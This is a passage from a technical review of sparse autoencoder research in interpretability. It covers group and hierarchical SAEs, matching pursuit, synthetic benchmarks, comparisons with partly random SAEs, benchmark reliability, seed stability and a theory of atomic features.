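|---|---|---|
| Neighbour distances | perpendicular | perpendicular |
| Vanilla and group lasso blocks | free | free |
| Grassmannian blocks | perpendicular | free |
| Tournament Top-K | perpendicular | strongly overlapping blocks exclude each other |
| Subspace-aware SAE | free | free, but assumed nearly perpendicular in the theory |

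On GPT-2 Small, Dalili and Mahdavi compared 4,096 groups of six directions with three ordinary SAEs that had the same total number of directions. The table gives the best score among the ordinary SAEs on each measure.

| Measure | Subspace-aware SAE | Best ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Model performance preserved | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Full absorption of first-letter features | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Average absorption of concept families | 23.9% | 46.4% |
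| Identifying the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Predicting activity from a description | 83.2% | 88.4% |

Concept families include weekdays, months and colours. The fourth measure is how accurately a classifier can identify, for example, which weekday a text mentions, using either one group or up to six latents. This is a fair comparison of how well the information is kept together, because both have at most six directions. The test of family absorption is less fair because it compares a whole group with individual latents. First-letter absorption is stronger evidence because that test scores individual coordinates in both kinds of SAE.

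### Parents, siblings and matching pursuit

Groups can also form a hierarchy. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, define a dictionary as conditionally orthogonal if

dᵢ · dⱼ = 0 whenever ℓ(i) ≠ ℓ(j)

where ℓ(i) is the level of concept i in the hierarchy. "Animal" would be perpendicular to "dog" and "wolf", but "dog" and "wolf" could be oblique because they are on the same level. The activation vector for a dog then contains the "animal" direction plus a perpendicular part that distinguishes dogs from other animals.

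The definition follows Park and colleagues' work on hierarchies. Because that work has been criticized, conditional orthogonality is better treated as a hypothesis than as an established property of networks.

To find such features, Costa and colleagues replaced the usual SAE encoder with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that chooses directions one at a time. Each step picks the direction with the largest dot product with the residual, the part of the activation vector that earlier steps have not captured, and then subtracts that direction's contribution from the residual.

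Let f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (1/2, √3/2), which are 60 degrees apart, and let the activation vector be 2f₁ + f₂ ≈ (2.5, 0.87). Its dot products with f₁ and f₂ are 2.5 and 2, so the algorithm chooses f₁ first. The steps below use the classical version, which compares absolute values and so can subtract a direction as well as add one.

| Step | Direction | Amount added | Code so far | Length of residual |
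|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f₁ | 2.5 | (2.5, 0) | 0.87 |
| 2 | f₂ | 0.75 | (2.5, 0.75) | 0.43 |
| 3 | f₁ | −0.375 | (2.125, 0.75) | 0.22 |
| 4 | f₂ | 0.1875 | (2.125, 0.9375) | 0.11 |

The code approaches the correct strengths, 2 and 1. A tied encoder would measure both features at once and return 2.5 and 2. Matching pursuit does better because it subtracts f₁ before it measures f₂, although it initially overestimates f₁ and underestimates f₂.

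After each step, the residual is perpendicular to the direction just chosen, but not necessarily to earlier ones. For two directions, every step after the first multiplies the residual's length by the absolute cosine between them, which is 1/2 here. If the features were perpendicular, two steps would leave no residual. A variant called orthogonal matching pursuit recalculates the strengths of all the directions chosen so far at each step, so it would also finish this example in two steps.

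Costa and colleagues tested their matching pursuit SAE on an artificial hierarchy with 11 parent concepts, three of which had three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs preserved the angles between siblings but tilted children towards their parents. Matryoshka SAEs kept the levels separate but gave siblings negative cosines. When siblings had low or moderate similarity, the matching pursuit SAE preserved the angles between them and kept the levels separate. When siblings were very similar, it still kept the levels separate but distorted the angles between siblings.

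In four image models, the matching pursuit SAE reconstructed activations more accurately than other SAEs with the same number of active latents. Its dictionary directions overlapped more overall, but the directions of latents that were active together overlapped less. Some of this pattern comes from the algorithm. After it subtracts one direction, nearly parallel directions have small dot products with the residual, so it rarely chooses them next. The lower overlap among active latents is therefore weak evidence that the network's own features are conditionally orthogonal.

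In models trained on both images and captions, the sequential encoder also found more features shared between the two, while ordinary SAEs mostly found features that responded to one or the other. Costa and colleagues suggest that first removing the part specific to images or text makes the shared part easier to find. They do not claim that their SAE is better in general, and note that it may work poorly on networks without a hierarchy.

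### What a group explains, and how its size is chosen

Suppose a language model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle, in order. The cosine is 0.62 between neighbouring days, −0.22 between days two apart and −0.90 between days three apart. Listing the days as seven separate directions records these values but doesn't explain them. As a group, the days can be described with two numbers, one for how strongly a weekday is present and one for its position on the circle. The angles then follow from the order of the days, because a rotation of 51.4 degrees turns each day into the next.

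Treating the days as a group also rules out some misleading descriptions of an activation vector. The directions for Monday and Wednesday add up to 1.25 times the direction for Tuesday, so if the days are seven separate features, a vector that points towards Tuesday could represent either Tuesday alone or Monday and Wednesday together. It must represent Tuesday if the days form a group in which only one occurs at a time.

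Mistral-7B appears to use circles like this. Dalili and Mahdavi found that the average codes for the months formed a ring in calendar order within one group of their SAE. Moving the model's activations around the rings for days and months changed its predictions about the calendar, which suggests that the model uses position on the ring to make them.

Whole groups of features also affected the model's predictions. In prompts where a weekday was expected, removing the weekday subspace reduced the probability of a weekday as the next word from 90% to 45%. In other prompts, adding a vector from that subspace raised the probability from 5% to 80%, while control vectors raised it to at most 12%.

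The axes inside a group remain arbitrary, because rotating them changes neither the reconstruction nor the block norm. Fel and colleagues use PCA to choose axes for display, but PCA doesn't give unique axes for points spaced evenly around a circle, because their variance is equal in every direction.

The size of a group can change what counts as a feature. For example, the weekdays in GPT-2 share the core of neurons that Shafran and colleagues found. If that core is perpendicular to a circle of days, the two together take up three dimensions. A three-dimensional group could hold both as one feature, while two-dimensional groups would have to separate the general idea of a weekday from the particular day. Larger groups can combine different concepts. One six-dimensional group in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region.

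Learning the right block size is difficult. When Jerpelea and Ananthram used a mixture of one-, two- and three-dimensional blocks, features settled in blocks of the wrong size early in training and stayed there. The nuclear norm penalty helps only partly. Dalili and Mahdavi found that, on artificial data, it reduced the effective dimension of groups matched to one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, which is still about four times the correct value.

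## How faithful the recovered features are

Dalili and Mahdavi could see that their groups had too many dimensions because they had built the features themselves. Nobody has a list of the true features of a real network, so researchers have to judge a language model's dictionary by indirect tests. Artificial data can show whether a dictionary that passes these tests is also correct.

### Artificial data with known features

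In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four SAE designs on 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. They drew the feature directions at random and made each activation vector from about 20 of them. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so its dictionary size and sparsity matched the data.

In one version, every feature was equally common. In the other, frequencies ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000, which is closer to what researchers see in language models.

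| Design | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, varied frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

With equal frequencies, only three of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Yet the three unsuccessful designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. With varied frequencies, all four designs explained about 71%. It was therefore impossible to tell from explained variance that most of the features were missing.

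TopK's near-perfect result shows that the activations contained enough information to identify the features. The true directions and strengths would also have explained all of the variance at the same L0, so the shortfall came from the SAEs. The task is still hard for a simple encoder because random directions in 100 dimensions overlap, with a typical cosine of 0.1. With 20 active features of strength 1, this overlap typically changes the reading of any other feature by about 0.45.

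The SAEs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, but these were largely the most common ones. With these frequencies, the most common 7 to 9% of features account for 50 to 60% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. An SAE could therefore correctly identify half of the features active on a typical input and still miss more than 90% of all features.

*SynthSAEBench* is a larger and more realistic test. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Two-thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is, and features with the same parent exclude one another. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because a language model probably has more features than any SAE has latents.

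The benchmark pairs each latent with a true feature and reports the average cosine between the paired directions. It also reports an F1 score for how well the latent's activity matches the feature's, which is 1 if both are active on exactly the same inputs. Matryoshka SAEs scored best on both measures even though they reconstructed the activations poorly. But their F1 reached only about 0.88, while linear classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.97.

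Matching pursuit SAEs, by contrast, reconstructed the activations best, but their latents scored poorly. Packing the benchmark's features into fewer dimensions improved their reconstruction further but made them even worse at recovering the features. They seem to have used accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the reconstruction error. The accurate reconstruction that Costa and colleagues reported on real image models is therefore weaker evidence that these SAEs found the right features.

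It is less clear which design is best. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench data, where TopK again did best and Matryoshka did worst. They used their own training settings and a slightly different recovery score, so the ranking probably depends on these choices as well as the design.

SynthSAEBench also varied the correlations between features. As the correlations increased, most SAEs explained more variance, but their latents became slightly worse at detecting features. The match between latent and feature directions showed no clear trend. The first two results fit the wrong-L0 experiment, in which SAEs reduced their error by mixing correlated features.

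However, these correlations were weak. The benchmark draws a Gaussian number for each feature and activates the feature if the number exceeds a threshold. In the standard setting, the typical correlation between two of these numbers is only about 0.05. In the strongest setting, a safeguard that keeps the correlations mathematically possible limits it to about 0.08. The hierarchies create much stronger dependence, but they were present throughout, so we can learn little from this experiment about the effects of strong correlations.

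### When the true features are far from orthogonal

Both tests use random directions, which are nearly perpendicular in a high-dimensional space. In SynthSAEBench, the average cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour is about 0.15, an angle of 81 degrees. For random directions like those of Korznikov and colleagues, it is about 0.35, or 70 degrees. Success on such data is therefore weak evidence that a method can recover features as closely aligned as neighbouring weekdays on a circle, which have a cosine of 0.62.

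In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) partially test more oblique features. They study the last step of a network, which turns activations into output scores and amplifies some directions far more than others. To imitate this, they made artificial activations from 16 random directions in eight dimensions, with two active at a time. They then stretched the space 100 times as much along the most amplified axis as along the least amplified one.

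Stretching one coordinate can make perpendicular features nearly parallel. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but multiplying the first coordinate by 100 turns them into (100, 1) and (100, −1), which are about one degree apart.

Xiao and Wilson trained SAEs on several versions of the data, converted the learned directions back to the original space and matched them with the true ones. The score is the average cosine between matched directions.

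| Data used for training | Recovery score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 |
| Stretched | 0.50 |
| Stretched by the inverse amounts | 0.48 |

Sixteen random directions would also score about 0.5 after the best one-to-one matching, so the SAEs seem to have learned almost nothing about the features in the stretched data. Stretching the data removed no information, because each stretch can be undone exactly.

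These results don't isolate the effect of angles, because stretching also changes how much each direction contributes to the error. An error along the most amplified axis counts 10,000 times as much as an equal error along the least amplified one, so an SAE that reconstructs the least amplified axis barely lowers its total error. Changing only the error measure might not solve this, since the encoder would still receive stretched inputs.

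The experiment shows that the choice of metric matters in practice. An ordinary SAE measures error with the dot product, so it can succeed in one set of coordinates and fail in another that contains the same information. No published test seems to have varied the angles between true features while keeping their frequencies, lengths and correlations fixed.

### Comparing trained SAEs with partly random ones

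For real activations, researchers can compare a trained SAE with one that had less opportunity to learn. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, along with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the write directions keep their random starting values, but the encoder learns normally.
- **Frozen encoder:** the read directions keep their random starting values, so the SAE learns only the write directions and how strong a reading must be to activate a latent.
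- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each write direction can move, but it must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

In the main comparison, the restricted versions scored close to fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). If high scores on the usual tests depended on finding true features, the restricted versions should have done much worse.

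For the interpretability score, a language model reads a description of a latent and predicts which of 100 passages activate it. Guessing would score 0.5. RAVEL measures causal editing by testing whether changing some latents can alter one fact without altering others. For example, a successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still treat French as the language spoken in Paris.

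The headline figures use the best restricted version for each test. The full results for BatchTopK give a different impression.

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Sparse probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
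| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

No restricted version did well on every test. The frozen decoder did well at probing but poorly at editing, while the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. The soft-frozen decoder also had the high interpretability score, whereas only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7.

The soft-frozen decoder is not very random, either. Its cosine limit of 0.8 lets each direction turn up to 37 degrees from where it started. A direction that starts perpendicular to a feature can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The encoder is also unrestricted.

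Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random starting direction has almost no chance of being within 37 degrees of any given feature. A latent that must stay within 37 degrees of its starting direction therefore can't learn the exact direction of most features, but it could still learn enough to be useful. When the researchers required a cosine of at least 0.95 with the starting direction, which allows a cosine of about 0.3 with a feature, the scores were 0.64 for probing and 0.68 for editing.

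They also repeated the comparison on another layer of Gemma, on Llama 3 8B and with three training seeds. Fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and were significantly better at single-latent probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20. Full training usually helps, but often by less than one would expect if these tests depended on finding the true features.

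Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on the usual tests are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. They stress that this is "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They suggest that an encoder may do well by choosing useful combinations from a large random dictionary, but do not claim to have confirmed this.

The frozen decoder's directions were random, so good scores on these tests are weak evidence that the angles in a dictionary match those in the network. One of their JumpReLU SAEs explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training, compared with 86% at the end, when most of its directions had barely moved. Some of the near-perpendicular angles in a trained dictionary may therefore be left over from its random starting point.

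### Which benchmark scores are reliable

Trained and partly random SAEs may also score similarly because the tests are too noisy or measure the wrong thing. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) audited six SAEBench measures. Chanin ran each measure repeatedly on the same SAE, checked whether scores rose during training and, where possible, compared the scores with how well SAEs recovered the true features in SynthSAEBench.

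The table gives the smallest difference between two single runs that is unlikely to be noise. It also gives the range of each measure's rank correlation with the match between learned and true directions, across settings such as the number of latents.

| Measure | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.004–0.008 with 113 datasets; 0.012–0.035 with five | 0.48 to 0.87 |
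| Automated interpretability | 0.016 | could not be tested |
| RAVEL, overall score | 0.004 | could not be tested |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.039–0.083 | −0.03 to 0.60 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.031–0.086 | −0.64 to 0.65 |

Sae-probes, the version of sparse probing with 113 datasets, was the most reliable measure. It could distinguish very different SAEs but was less able to distinguish variants of the same design. Interpretability and RAVEL gave consistent scores, but both need real language, so Chanin couldn't compare them with true features. Their scores may consistently reflect something other than fidelity.

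Chanin recommends against using targeted probe perturbation or spurious correlation removal. The latter tests whether removing latents can correct a classifier that has learned a false association, such as one between gender and occupation. In some settings, both scores fell as the SAEs trained. Even in the standard setting for spurious correlation removal, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

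These findings weaken some of the earlier comparisons. ICA's lead over SAEs on targeted probe perturbation deserves little weight, and so does C2R's advantage on the same test. ICA's sparse probing results are more credible.

For the partly random SAEs, the difference of 0.03 in single-latent sparse probing is smaller than the 0.035 that Chanin considers reliable with five datasets. The difference of 0.03 in interpretability is above the threshold of 0.016, so it is probably real. Both thresholds account only for noise from running the test, and differences between training runs add more.

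Even the most reliable measure has not been validated for features whose directions are far from perpendicular. Chanin's comparison with true features used SynthSAEBench, whose feature directions are nearly perpendicular. A measure that works there might still miss errors in the angles between closely related features.

### Whether another run finds the same features

In 2025, Paulo and Belrose reported that SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds learned substantially different features. According to Chanin's summary, only about 30% of the features appeared in both runs.

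An unstable direction can still belong to a stable subspace. Suppose one run describes a four-dimensional subspace with a direction along each axis, and another uses these four directions:

(1, 1, 1, 1)/2, (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 and (1, −1, −1, 1)/2

Every cosine between a direction in the first run and one in the second is 1/2 or −1/2. A researcher who requires a cosine of at least 0.7 would find no shared features, even though both runs found the same subspace.

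Something similar seems to happen in trained SAEs. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a June 2026 study in which Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and lie in low-dimensional subspaces that recur across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues attribute the instability to there being several equally good ways to choose axes within the subspace, as in factor rotation, rather than to the features being just noise.

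If that is correct, the angle between two unstable latents is largely arbitrary, but the angle between two reproducible subspaces may still be informative. That would also be a reason to use methods that return whole subspaces. However, a subspace's recurrence does not prove that the network uses it as a unit, since SAEs trained on the same data can make the same mistakes.

Ghosh and colleagues studied whether more training data makes individual features more reproducible. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million activation vectors from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, then compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million.

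They matched the latents one to one with those in the reference SAE, once by read direction and once by write direction. The table shows how often a latent had the same partner both times. A strict match also requires a cosine above 0.7 for both the read and write directions.

| Training data | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, strict match | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
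| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

More data clearly helped, but strict matches were still a minority. Reconstruction approached that of the reference SAE much sooner, and many other benchmark scores fluctuated without a clear trend. An SAE can therefore behave much like another before it has learned the same features.

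The SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues compare may have started from the same random weights rather than from different random seeds. In two of the three matched pairs they give as examples, the latent has the same number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely among thousands of latents without a shared start. If the SAEs did start from the same weights, some of their agreement comes from that, and independently trained SAEs would agree less.

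Ghosh and colleagues also give conditions under which training on a random sample gives the same features as training on the full data, once both are large enough. Training must find a nearly optimal dictionary, and there must be only one optimal dictionary, apart from the order of its latents. When several sets of axes are equally good, the second condition fails, and adding data does not determine which set training finds.

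Ghosh and colleagues also tried choosing unusually varied activation vectors instead of a random sample. This raised interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons but generally made reconstruction worse. The chosen vectors were longer than average and did not represent the normal range of activations. An SAE can therefore become easier to interpret while describing the network's typical behaviour less well.

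### A theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues argue that networks could have a single correct set of features, even though unstable SAE features are often taken as evidence that they don't. In their theory, every activation vector is a sum of at most K features from a fixed set, which they call atoms. An SAE finds only some of the atoms, and which ones it finds depends on its size and training data.

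The atoms don't have to be nearly perpendicular, but no combination of up to 2K of them may come close to cancelling out. Each combination must be at least γ times as long as its vector of strengths, for some fixed γ between 0 and 1. Two atoms with cosine c and strengths of 1 and −1 produce a combination √(1 − c) times as long as their vector of strengths. If γ is 0.5, this allows cosines of up to 0.75, although combinations of more atoms add further limits.

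Peng and colleagues prove that the atoms are unique if they occur in enough different combinations. No other dictionary can describe every activation vector exactly with fewer features per input. A smaller dictionary can describe every vector exactly only if it sometimes uses at least twice as many features for an input.

Their second result, the recovery principle, concerns SAEs with too few latents for all the atoms. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active. Let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms except the m most common. An SAE with m latents is guaranteed to recover atom i if

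pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the number of atoms or latents. For example, if C is 2 and the rarer atoms' shares add up to 0.1, the SAE recovers every atom that is active on at least 20% of inputs. As the SAE grows, T(m) shrinks and the guarantee covers more atoms.

The proof assumes that the SAE uses the correct K, that no atom always occurs with another, and that the reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. The last assumption is hard to meet. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, the SAEs had the right size and sparsity but left 29% of the variance unexplained, even though the true dictionary would have left no error.

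The guarantee can also be very weak. In SynthSAEBench, the 12,288 rarest features are each active on at least 0.05% of inputs, so their shares add up to more than 6. Since no feature is active on more than 40% of inputs, the recovery principle guarantees nothing for an SAE with 4,096 latents unless C is below 0.07. Even so, SAEs recover some of those features, and Peng and colleagues found much better recovery in simulations than their bound implies.

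The theory is therefore more useful for its qualitative predictions. Peng and colleagues tested three of them using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. They trained the SAEs on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole passage into a single vector.

1. **Features in small SAEs should reappear in larger ones.** About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE.
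2. **SAEs trained on different data should share the features that are common in both.** Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across datasets. For PCA, the figure was at most 15%, with a median of 1%.
3. **Large enough SAEs should recover both general and specific features.** For word prefixes, cities and species, average recovery at every level of the hierarchy was highest in the two largest SAEs.

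A match required a cosine of at least 0.7, or an angle of at most about 46 degrees. This threshold is lenient for studying exact angles but far above chance. Among 131,072 random directions in 3,072 dimensions, the best match for a given direction would have a cosine of about 0.08.

The 70% figure is compatible with the finding that only about 30% of features recur across seeds. Finding a small SAE's directions in a much larger dictionary is easier than matching two dictionaries of the same size, and the studies used different models. Peng and colleagues also found that common features were more likely to persist. That agrees with the artificial data, where SAEs recovered common features and missed rare ones.

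In a series of increasingly large SAEs, a feature for words that begin with "a" first became harder to find, then reappeared. The theory predicts this, because a medium-sized SAE may combine a general feature with each of its specific ones, but the effect may come mainly from too low an L0 (the number of active latents per input). The smaller SAEs had a lower L0 than the largest ones, and the effect disappeared when Peng and colleagues raised it to match.

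The predictions are a fair test of whether some SAE features are stable, but a weaker test of whether atoms exist. Texts about music or food would form similar clusters in any reasonable embedding, and SAEs of different sizes might find those clusters even if the model did not build its embeddings from atoms. PCA is an easy baseline to beat because its directions are unstable when their variances are nearly equal. A better control would repeat the tests on models with random weights. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs found features even in randomly initialised transformers.

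Even if the theory is right, it does not always determine the angles between features. When a specific feature j never occurs without a general feature i, Peng and colleagues point out that the same activations have many equally sparse descriptions:

zᵢaᵢ + zⱼaⱼ = (zᵢ + λzⱼ)aᵢ + zⱼ(aⱼ − λaᵢ), for any λ ≥ 0

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the two directions, and zᵢ and zⱼ are their strengths. Suppose "dog" and "golden retriever" have the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). With λ = 1, the direction for "golden retriever" becomes (−1, 1), which is 135 degrees from "dog". The reconstruction is identical, and both features are active on the same inputs as before. The theory therefore guarantees that a large enough SAE can learn when such features are active, but not that it can recover the angle between them.
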